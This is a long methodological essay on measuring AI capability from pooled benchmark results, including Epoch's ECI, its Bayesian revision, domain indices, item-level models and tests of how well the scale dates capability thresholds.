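Early studies disagreed about how many abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found one general factor. According to the blog, such conflicts arise partly because factor analysis needs tests that cover all the relevant aspects of intelligence. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto described a few components underlying scores on many benchmarks.

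*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Burnham took each model's best score across reasoning settings, converted the scores to log-odds, and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar cases. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance. Its listed weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so it looks like general capability.

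Pooling models from different generations also inflates the share of variance that the first principal component explains. If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.30, the first component explains 37% of their standardised variance. At 0.86, the pooled correlation in the example, it explains 87%. Filling in missing scores with averages from similar models may inflate the share further, because an average is likely to leave out some of what is peculiar to a model.

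The second component separates tests of acting as an agent from tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It has positive weights for The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and for two tests of operating a computer. It has negative weights for VideoMME (−0.35), a video-understanding test, and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all OpenAI's. Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape and found the second only borderline significant, so the weights of individual benchmarks are uncertain.

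Burnham considers two explanations for the large first component. A single underlying ability may govern performance on very different tasks, or the abilities may be separate but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities.

Which of these explanations is correct affects how well old correlations between test suites will hold. If developers' priorities produce the correlations, a change in priorities can weaken them, and scores on a coding benchmark may stop tracking scores in mathematics. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they can't have practised, to see whether the scores still follow the first component. However, outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on.

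### Different developers, different strengths

Epoch also publishes versions of the ECI for individual domains. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in one domain. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

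Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher depends on the test suite. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 on the general index. Astra's Math-ECI of 170 was a record when Lee wrote. On the software engineering version, SWE-ECI, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Of the two, only Astra has crossed a threshold of 165 on the general index, and only Fable 5.1 has crossed it on SWE-ECI. The three-point gap on SWE-ECI equals about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

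Part of this pattern persists across generations. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher in software engineering than expected from their general ECI. They score lower in mathematics, though the difference was under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An analyst can adjust for the usual profile of a developer's models, but the mathematics results show that the adjustment can go out of date.

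These domain scores can be rough because Epoch will score a model on as few as two benchmarks in the domain. Epoch estimates the error partly by drawing benchmarks at random with replacement, so when a model has only two, half the draws contain the same benchmark twice.

The domain scores also can't show whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They would still show a sudden jump by one model, or a developer's move from below average to above average in a domain.

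High correlations within a set of benchmarks also give no information about domains outside it. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks and made a separate joint fit to calculate a Cyber ECI. Everyday office work may be another gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led the ECI at the time.

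### The same total from different questions

Models can differ in their strengths within a single benchmark too. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 open language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method, the latent space item response model, adds one term to the Rasch model:

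ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − d.

As before, θ is the language model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The method also places every language model and question on a two-dimensional map, where d is the distance between a model and a question. The smaller d is, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

Two language models of equal ability can have different chances of answering equally difficult questions. With θ − b = 2, a model has a 73% chance of answering a question at distance 1 and a 27% chance at distance 3. If the first model is at distance 1 from question A and 3 from question B, and the second is at distance 3 from A and 1 from B, each model would average one correct answer out of two. Under the Rasch model, both would have the same chance on each question, and any difference in their results would be due to chance.

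In the real data, a version of Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 3,239 correctly, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. If each model's correct answers had been spread randomly across the questions, that number would have been about 2,830, so their correct answers overlap only moderately more than they would by chance.

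Much of the pattern on the map comes from which answer is correct for each question. On a task called Web of Lies, the model BgGPT got right all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and got wrong all 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. A model could get either of their totals, 49% and 51%, by always giving the same answer, so the similar totals are weak evidence of equal ability. If an analyst used only the "Yes" questions as an anchor, BgGPT would score 100% and Hebrew-Gemma 0%.

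Luo and colleagues therefore added another term to the fit, to capture how well each language model does on questions with a particular correct answer. They ranked the models with and without this term in the score, keeping the rest of the fit unchanged. Removing it moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places, or 22 when they let the term vary from task to task.

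The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better, even if the adjustment makes statistical sense. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models twice, once by scoring the answer option's label, such as "B", and once by scoring its text. Adjusting for label effects lowered the rank correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88.

Including the distances improved predictions of hidden answers in all ten trials on a sample of 100 models, even after accounting for the task and the correct answer. The added term resembles differential item functioning, except that it applies to each language model separately instead of to a group. The data come from open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current frontier models.

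### Testing whether benchmarks agree

Researchers often validate a new benchmark by correlating its scores with those of an established one. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using results up to January 2024 from more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They found that the measured agreement depends heavily on three choices that researchers often make without explanation.

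The choice of reference benchmark matters because established benchmarks rank models differently. AlpacaEval 2, which scores responses to instructions, had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the LMSys Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. The Arena and MT-Bench are supposed to measure similar abilities. Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining all suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging each model's win rate against the other models.

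The measured agreement between two benchmarks depends on how many models are compared and how close they are in rank. With few models, the correlation varies a lot from sample to sample. For the Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. Agreement is also lower among models with adjacent ranks than among models from the whole range, and Perlitz and colleagues report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models. They recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models and reporting agreement separately for groups of models with neighbouring ranks.

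Choosing models at random makes the correlation steadier but can also inflate it by mixing generations. Results for neighbouring models are more useful for dating a threshold, and the analyst should group models by release date as well as by rank.

The standard for high agreement also has to depend on the correlation measure. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, was about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau, which uses only their rankings, for the same benchmarks and models. On the line Perlitz and colleagues fitted, a tau of 0.70 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.81. A researcher who calls anything above 0.8 "high" could therefore find high agreement with Pearson's correlation but not with Kendall's tau, using the same data.

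Perlitz and colleagues compare a new benchmark's correlation with a reference to the correlations that other benchmarks have with the same reference, rather than to a fixed cutoff. The new benchmark passes unless its correlation is more than one standard deviation below their average. This method allows for the range of models tested, but it is lenient, because about 84% of benchmarks would pass if the correlations were normally distributed. It also can't detect a fault that all the benchmarks share, such as an advantage for models trained on multiple-choice questions.

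Following all the recommendations reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. The measurement of agreement is therefore more repeatable, but this doesn't make the benchmarks valid.

Two benchmarks can correlate perfectly and still give different dates for the same threshold. Suppose every model's log-odds are 1.39 lower on benchmark B than on benchmark A. The correlation between the log-odds is 1, but a model that scores 50% on B scores 80% on A. Models will reach 50% on A first, perhaps by a year or more, and the correlation does not measure that gap. To date thresholds, the analyst has to estimate the benchmarks' difficulties as well as their agreement.

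### Choosing tasks that give the expected ranking

If indicator tasks are chosen because they reproduce an accepted ranking, their agreement with it isn't evidence for either the tasks or the ranking. Suppose three models are equally good and an analyst tries 20 independent sets of tasks. Each set has a one-in-six chance of putting the models in the expected order, so there is a 97% chance that at least one set will.

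*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that selects tasks partly in this way. An AI agent builds coding benchmarks from the company's past code changes and tests them on four Claude models, which people have sorted into tiers by release order and public results. In the main study, the system accepted a benchmark only if every model beat every model from a lower tier by at least 5 points and all scores were between 10% and 85%. If a benchmark failed, the agent revised it and tried again.

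In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, a gap too small for the system to accept. The agent replaced 81 of the 96 tasks with ones that involved larger code changes, and the scores became 67% and 59%. Larger changes may well be a better test of coding ability, but the new benchmark is not independent evidence that Opus 4.7 is the better model, because the system would have rejected it if the gap had stayed at 2 points.

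This kind of selection can also discard real differences between models. One candidate benchmark put a bottom-tier model above a middle-tier one in two rounds and on a separate set of tasks, with a combined p-value of 0.049. The developers rejected the benchmark. The result might have been chance, or the bottom-tier model might have been better at that kind of work. The replacement benchmark used a newer set of models and did not test the pair again.

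Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge the circularity, and they tested the accepted benchmarks on models and settings not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low effort. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks measure something beyond the quirks of the original four models. But each comparison uses only one developer's models, so neither tests whether using Claude models for selection favours Claude over GPT.

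They also shuffled the model labels, so that no true order existed, and found that at most 1.4% of simulations passed within five attempts. The 5-point margin makes a lucky pass much rarer than in the example of three equal models. But each simulated attempt was a fresh random sample, whereas the real agent revises the tasks after looking at what went wrong.

Deliberately broken graders provide the clearest evidence that a correct ranking is not enough to show that a test measures coding ability. One grader read only the coding agent's account of its work, not the code, yet it still put all five pairs of models from different tiers in the expected order. The system rejected it only because the scores, 90% to 96%, were too high. Stronger models apparently also write more convincing reports, so a test of report writing could have passed as a test of coding if its scores had been lower.

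It is safer to choose the tasks for their content, or with one group of models, and then check the ranking on other models. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which studies benchmarks built by language models, withholds some models' reference scores and work records during construction. It then measures how often the new benchmark puts pairs of models in the same order as the reference benchmark, counting ties as errors. This can reveal tasks that fit only the models used to choose them, but not faults in the reference benchmark, since that benchmark also supplies the accepted ranking of the withheld models. For dating thresholds, the withheld models should also be newer than the ones used to choose the tasks, because the analyst will apply the benchmark to later generations.

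## A scale fitted to pooled benchmark results, and the tests of it

Linking benchmarks two at a time fails when few models have scores on both, as with GSM8K and the mock mathematics contest. A joint fit uses all the available scores at once, so it can connect two benchmarks with no model in common through other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues built the scale behind the ECI this way.

### The fit, step by step

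The model is the two-parameter logistic model, applied to a benchmark's average score instead of to single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the AI model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues start from the simpler idea that a score rises in a straight line with capability between a floor and a ceiling, and use the S-curve as a smooth version of it. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

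Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing, and the average model has about seven. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A model with only one score doesn't help link benchmarks, because its capability can be set to reproduce that score almost exactly. Each additional score also constrains the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

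The fit estimates 253 numbers: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two values that WinoGrande fixes. There are about five scores per estimated number. A least-squares program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. It also adds a penalty for large values (L² regularisation). Without it, the estimated capability of a model with 100% on every benchmark would rise without limit. The penalty also pulls models with little data towards the middle of the scale.

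With WinoGrande as the anchor, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65. One unit on this scale is roughly 24 ECI points.

The error bars in the paper show how far a position has to move before the fit's total loss rises by 5%, so they are not confidence intervals. If the errors in the scores were independent and equally large, a conventional 95% interval would end where the loss had risen by about 0.4%, so the published bars are probably much wider.

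Ho and colleagues expect the fit to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve and give little information about the capability level at which a model would score 50%. A threshold set at the difficulty of such a benchmark will probably be too high, and will move down as stronger models take the test.

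### Mixed setups and the best score

Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup. The other scores came from outside sources, which generally used different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out the many specialised agent systems that developers have built for SWE-bench Verified. These systems are rarely tested on other benchmarks, and their scores could make the underlying model look more capable than it is.

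The fit used the highest score when a model had scores from several settings, which favours models tested in more settings. Suppose the setup changes a model's log-odds by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, or about 7 percentage points near 50%. The best of two results is then, on average, 0.17 above the model's mean, and the best of ten is 0.46 above it. The difference of 0.29 equals 1.4 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and 3.7 points on one with a slope of 0.08. At the frontier's recent pace, that is five weeks to three months of progress.

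Adding benchmarks does not average out this error if the same model gets more attempts than others on all of them, because the bonus from extra attempts is always positive. If every model had the same number of attempts, the bonus would only make each benchmark look slightly easier in the fit, and no model would gain on another. But frontier models appear on more benchmarks than other models do, and testers probably also try them in more settings.

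A good argument for taking the maximum is that a threshold date is supposed to show when a model could do something, and a poor setup can hide an ability the model has. The argument works only if testers made a similar effort with old and new models.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers' choice of which results to publish could also bias the index. It tries to limit this bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. These dilute the selectively published results, which remain in the fit.

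### The Bayesian revision

The current ECI keeps the same curve but treats errors differently. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and a way to compare models directly. The program produces several thousand plausible sets of values, called draws, instead of one best set. A model's ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

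The fit assumes that scores scatter around the curve according to a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%. (This σ_b is a number for each benchmark and has nothing to do with the function σ above.) With σ_b at 0.10, the scatter is as follows:

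| Expected score | Standard deviation, percentage points | The same, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last column shows why a score near the ceiling gives little information about where a model falls on the scale. Least squares handles such scores less well because it treats a five-point miss at 95% the same as one at 50%.

A benchmark with a σ_b of 0.10 is as noisy as a test with 25 questions. Most benchmarks have far more questions than that, so much of the noise must come from other sources, such as different setups, specialised models or a curve of the wrong shape. The fit estimates σ_b separately for each benchmark and gives less weight to those that disagree with the rest. This is sensible if the disagreement comes from careless testing, but if a benchmark disagrees because it measures a different ability, giving it less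 weight moves the index further towards whatever most of the benchmarks measure.

The fit also treats the noise in each score as independent. If a developer's scaffold raises all its models' scores on ten benchmarks, the fit counts those scores as ten separate pieces of evidence for high capability, so the interval is too narrow.

Epoch requires a model to have four scores between 10% and 90%, while in the paper any four were enough. Epoch uses all of a qualifying model's scores, including those near 0% and 100%. The fit makes no assumption about how capability depends on release date, computation or developer. This helps with dating, because an upward trend in the index cannot come from an assumption that newer models are better.

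### What fixing two models does to the intervals

In each draw, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. If C_S and C_G are their capabilities before this step, then

ECI = 130 + 20 (C − C_S) / (C_G − C_S).

This leaves the two anchors with no interval, as Epoch AI points out. The other models' intervals include the uncertainty about the anchors and show where each model stands relative to them.

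To see how much, let t be a model's position between the anchors, so that t is 0 at 130 and 1 at 150. Suppose each model's capability before the rescaling has an independent error with standard deviation u, measured in ECI points. The standard deviation of the model's ECI is then approximately

u √(1 + (1 − t)² + t²).

| ECI of a model other than the anchors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 126 | 1.6u |
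| 140 | 1.2u |
| 150 | 1.4u |
| 167 | 2.3u |
| 174 | 2.7u |

These factors only illustrate the effect, because models share benchmarks and so their real errors are not independent. They show that a recent model can have a wide interval even if Epoch has tested it as thoroughly as GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a record according to Epoch AI. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which is only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any error in the distance between those two anchors produces a larger error in Fable 5.2's score.

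Models far above the anchors share most of this error, so their separate intervals are a poor guide to the difference between them. For two models at 172 and 174, treating the intervals as independent would give the difference a standard deviation of 3.7u. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the correct figure is 1.4u, because a stretched scale moves both models up together. Two intervals can therefore overlap heavily even when the order of the models is fairly certain. The right way to compare two models is to count the draws from a Bayesian fit in which one is above the other.

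The uncertainty in a crossing date also depends on the kind of threshold. A threshold of 150 means "as capable as GPT-5", so GPT-5 reaches it by definition, and the only doubt is whether an earlier model reached it first. A threshold of 50% on WeirdML corresponds to that benchmark's difficulty, which has its own uncertainty interval. The analyst should therefore compare the model's capability with the benchmark's difficulty in each draw, instead of comparing the model's average capability with a fixed value.

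Scores on the index can also change after publication. Epoch AI warns that new results can slightly shift a model's ECI even if its own data have not changed, because all the scores are estimated together. Epoch may also revise the two calibration points one day. A model just above a threshold in one edition can fall below it in the next, so a threshold date should be reported with the edition of the index used to estimate it.

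### Perfect scores

A beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes such scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before the fit. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that this adjustment affects the index.

Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%. The size of this correction is arbitrary, and it acts on the strongest models, so it could affect their estimated positions on the scale. For example, a model with a perfect score on a benchmark with a σ_b of 0.10 might have two candidate positions, one with an expected score of 90% and one with 99%. Under the formula, recording the perfect score as 99.99% instead would make the evidence for the higher position over the lower one about 140 times stronger. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.21, the two positions are 11 ECI points apart. The model's other scores will limit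 the effect.

The correction also ignores the length of the test. A model with a true success rate of 95% has about a one in ten chance of answering every question correctly on a 45-question test, and would almost never do so on a 1,000-question test. The correction records a perfect score on either test as 99.9%. Estimating σ_b for each benchmark partly compensates, since scores on short tests should be noisier, but fitting the number of right and wrong answers instead of each score would avoid the problem.

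### Prediction, order and distance

Ho and colleagues used cross-validation to compare the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, repeatedly predicting a tenth of the data from the rest. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the held-out scores, with a typical error of 9.9 percentage points. The straight line explained 86.8%, with a typical error of 9.7 points. The Akaike criterion, another common measure of fit, slightly favoured the S-curve.

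So the scale contains information about scores that played no part in the fit. But hiding scores at random is an easy test of the link between generations, because most of the remaining scores come from the same model as the hidden score or from others of its generation. If the fit placed all recent models and benchmarks too high by the same amount, it would still correctly predict recent models' scores on recent benchmarks. Only scores that cross generations, such as an old model's result on a new benchmark, could reveal such an error, and they are a small part of the average. A harder test would hide those scores together and predict them from the rest.

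The two curves also give different distances between scores. On the S-curve, a rise in a model's benchmark score from 50% to 65% is a gain of 0.62 in log-odds, while a rise from 80% to 95% is a gain of 1.56, two and a half times as much. On the clipped line, the two gains are equal. Using many benchmarks reduces this difference between the curves, because a model near the ceiling of one test is usually in the middle range of another. Still, if the data fit both curves equally well, they can't be used to determine which distances are right.

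*FAQ* calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* says that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, and compares the ECI to IQ. As when ability was rewritten as e^θ earlier, a different scale can give the same predicted scores but different distances between models. Only the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve in C rules out such a change of scale. I think the objection limits what an "ECI point" means, but it does not affect the order of the models.

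Comparing rankings cannot show whether a scale dates thresholds correctly, because two scales can rank models identically and still give different dates. Ho and colleagues note that their rankings broadly match what users would expect, with GPT-5 above o3, and FrontierMath Tier 4 harder than a test of visual physics puzzles. But suppose four models came out a year apart, and one scale puts them at 0, 1, 2 and 3 while another puts them at 0, 1, 2 and 6. The rank correlation between the scales is 1. On the first scale, progress is steady and the trend line reaches 2.5 halfway through the last year. On the second, the last year brought four times as much progress as the year before, and the line reaches 2.5 about six weeks into that last year.

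Two indexes with a high rank correlation can still rank individual models very differently. If an outside index and the ECI ranked the same 74 models with a Spearman correlation of 0.84, the typical difference in a model's rank would be 12 places. Part of the correlation would come from mixing old and new models, because nearly any two tests put those in the same order.

### Changing the anchor and the data

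Changing the anchor is a weak test of the scale. Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande as the anchor, and also tried fixing two models, as the ECI now does. They describe the resulting changes in estimated capabilities as generally very small. We would expect small changes even if the scale were badly linked, because without the penalty for large values, a new anchor would change only the scale's zero and unit. The test can detect side effects of the penalty or a program's failure to find the best fit, but not an anchor that has become easier for newer models.

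They also varied how many benchmarks a model must have taken to be included. With a lower minimum, the positions stayed similar, but more models landed implausibly high or low. This supports the filter and suggests caution about models that only just pass it.

Adding older data is a more informative test. The main analysis starts in 2023, and the researchers repeated it with about 100 earlier scores added. The paper gives the capabilities of five OpenAI models from both fits. The last two columns show these capabilities as shares of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

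| Model | Main fit | With earlier data | Share, main fit | Share, with earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 47% | 46% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 2.26 | 65% | 65% |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 2.48 | 87% | 87% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 2.61 | 100% | 100% |

The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shrank by 6%, but the models between them stayed at almost the same relative positions, so nearly all of the change is in the scale's unit. Telling whether a model has moved between two editions therefore requires comparing its position as a share of that distance, or fixing the scores of two models. Estimates for older models are less certain. GPT-3 comes out 0.61 below GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues consider their estimates for that period especially unreliable because the data are so sparse.

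To test whether the result depended on the choice of benchmarks, they refitted the scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of the set. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. No small group of benchmarks seems to account for the trend. Some of the spread may again come from changes in the scale's unit.

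Randomly removing benchmarks cannot detect an error that most of them share. If developers have prepared newer models for multiple-choice questions, any random selection will contain multiple-choice benchmarks, and the trend will be too steep every time. The published result also covers only the average rate of progress. Individual models could move up or down by a month's progress or more without changing that average, and a threshold date often depends on one or two models. It would be simple to also publish the spread of each model's position over the same 100 fits.

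### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers tune their models to well-known tests. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers had published a score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks created since 2024, of which nine were optimized-for and ten were not. They then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group.

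Two separate fits have no common scale, so one benchmark had to appear in both. The researchers used each benchmark in turn as the shared one and averaged the results. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher in the fit to benchmarks that developers report, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the shared benchmark, and averaged 0.22, so the gap is not statistically significant.

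The test is too imprecise to rule out a problem, though. If the random differences were roughly normal, a p-value of 0.22 would mean that a gap would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. This imprecision is expected because each comparison relies on a single benchmark to connect the two scales.

The test compares reported and unreported benchmarks, so it would detect tuning to particular benchmarks but could miss the effect of practice at a type of task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied. Such practice can also raise scores on benchmarks that no developer has reported. And because the result is an average over models, it does not show whether newer models benefit more from tuning than older ones, which is what matters for dating when thresholds were crossed.

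### Benchmarks that fit badly

The fit describes some benchmarks better than others. On average, it explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the quality of the fit, because the same scores were used to determine the curves. They also depend on the range of models, since a benchmark is easier to fit when it has results from both weak and strong models.

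Benchmarks can fit the scale poorly for several reasons. Residuals on GeoBench and SWE-bench Verified differ by developer, which suggests specialisation. CommonSenseQA 2.0 has too few results to judge. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, most scores are so low that the data barely determine the curve. Removing all badly fitting benchmarks would improve the statistics but could also remove evidence that models have different strengths.

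Another approach is to add dimensions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rates every model on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The weight of each ability varies by benchmark, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four-axis fit did better than a one-axis fit by about 1,000, with an error of 33, on a measure of how well a fit predicts left-out scores. The extra assumptions described below improved the four-axis fit by about 107 on the same measure.

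This is strong evidence against a single ability for the whole dataset, but the dataset also includes human groups. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and near chance on hard science questions, and many models do the opposite. Much of the gain may therefore come from fitting people and models together, and less from differences between models.

More axes also make positions harder to determine. Only 6% of the table has scores, partly because the researchers enter each level of reasoning effort as a separate test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes, so the researchers assumed an order among the human groups and an expected improvement between successive releases in a model family. The second assumption is awkward for dating thresholds because it builds in some of the progress that the scale should measure.

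Even then, four of the ten runs arrived at a second solution that fit the scores equally well. It placed nine small models from 2023 and 2024 lower on the agent axis, and nine models from 2022 and 2023 higher. Using a single axis avoids this instability, but it requires assuming that the differences in strengths are noise.

### Fitting questions or whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues fit their scale to average benchmark scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. Using averages lets them include a wider range of benchmarks than earlier work that applied item response theory to AI models, but it makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks.

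Suppose a model has scores on two equally informative benchmarks. The first implies an ECI of 150 and the second 156, so the fit puts the model at about 153. If someone randomly splits the first benchmark in half and reports a score for each half, the fit then uses three benchmarks, which imply 150, 150 and 156, and the model's ECI falls to 152. That one-point drop equals almost four weeks of progress at the frontier's pace, even though the model has answered no new questions.

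The Bayesian version has the same weakness because it treats the noise in the two halves of a split benchmark as independent. Splitting a benchmark can also add a model to the index by turning its three usable scores into four. Something similar can happen when a benchmark has separate tiers, or when the fit includes both old and corrected versions. A domain with many overlapping benchmarks then counts for more than a domain with a single large test.

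A question-level fit counts each question once, however the questions are grouped into benchmarks, so long benchmarks dominate. MMLU has about 16,000 questions and GPQA Diamond has 198, so MMLU would have about 80 times the influence if the questions were equally informative. Weighting benchmarks equally and weighting questions equally are both choices about what the scale should measure, and the analyst has to defend one of them or set the weights directly.

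Questions from one benchmark also share a prompt, a scoring rule and often a scaffold. Changing the harness can shift a model's results on all of them, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A simple question-level fit treats the answers as independent, given the model's ability, so its error estimate would be far too small. Adding a term for each combination of model and benchmark would account for this shared effect.

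Question-level data helps with linking mainly because the analyst can check each question separately. A benchmark's average can stay the same while some questions become easier for newer models and others harder. The analyst can use the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to find the questions whose difficulty has changed, then link the scale through those that have stayed stable.

Question-level data also allow shorter tests. In the two-parameter model, a question's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is its slope and P is the chance of success. A question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives about as much information as five questions of the same slope with a 95% chance. An adaptive test therefore chooses each new question to suit the model's estimated ability. Two models may then answer almost entirely different questions, so any error in the estimated difficulties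 directly affects the comparison between them.

### Refits by setup, developer and generation

Ho and colleagues do not report refitting the scale by setup, developer or generation. In their robustness appendix, they promise a check that accounts for the evaluation setup but report no result for it.

A simple check would be to refit the scale using each model's lowest score instead of its highest, wherever there are several. If a model crossed a threshold in both fits, the choice of score would not matter. A second check would be to fit only the benchmarks that Epoch ran itself and compare the distances with those from outside scores. The original data has five such benchmarks, so many models would fail the four-score rule, and Epoch would need to run more tests.

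The four-axis study comes close to refitting the scale with each test setup entered separately. It includes a one-axis version that treats each level of a model's reasoning effort as a separate entry, whereas Epoch publishes one value per model based on its best scores. The results differ from Epoch's, but the study also used more benchmarks, removed eight that are easy for people, and added human groups, so the differences cannot be attributed to the setup.

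An analyst could check invariance across developers by leaving out one company's models, estimating the difficulties and slopes from the rest, and then placing the omitted models on that scale. If Claude models scored three points lower on a scale fitted without them than on one fitted with them, the scale would not be invariant. Existing evidence on specialisation makes some shift likely, but residuals and principal components do not show how large it would be in ECI points or months.

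Anthropic publishes its own index. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, it uses Epoch's method and adds results from internal benchmarks. Comparing the two indices would in principle show how much the extra benchmarks matter, but Anthropic has released its values only as a plot, and outsiders would need the underlying scores to repeat the fit.

The most important test for dates is to refit the scale separately to older and newer models. The analyst would estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope from each group and check whether the two sets of estimates agree. A benchmark that had become easier by 0.8 log-odds would stand out if the others had stayed the same. A related test would use only the benchmarks that existed before each model's release, or only those that came later, because developers cannot have tuned a model to a benchmark that did not yet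 exist.

Such a refit needs models from both generations with middling scores on the same benchmark, and these are scarce. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that the eight benchmarks most typical of its older question-answering axis were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and proposes running them on current models. That would fill gaps in the table, but most models already scored around 90% on these benchmarks, so current models would probably score too high to be placed precisely. Running older models on tests of medium difficulty would help more, where those models are still available.

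A simulation could show how much drift would go undetected in the present data. Ho and colleagues simulated scores to test how quickly their method would detect faster progress, but they assigned each simulated model a random quarter of the benchmarks, whereas real models are mostly tested on the benchmarks of their own time. A simulation with the real pattern of missing scores and a known advantage for newer models would show how far the fit misplaces those models and whether the 90% intervals still contain their true positions.

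## Scales tied to human performance

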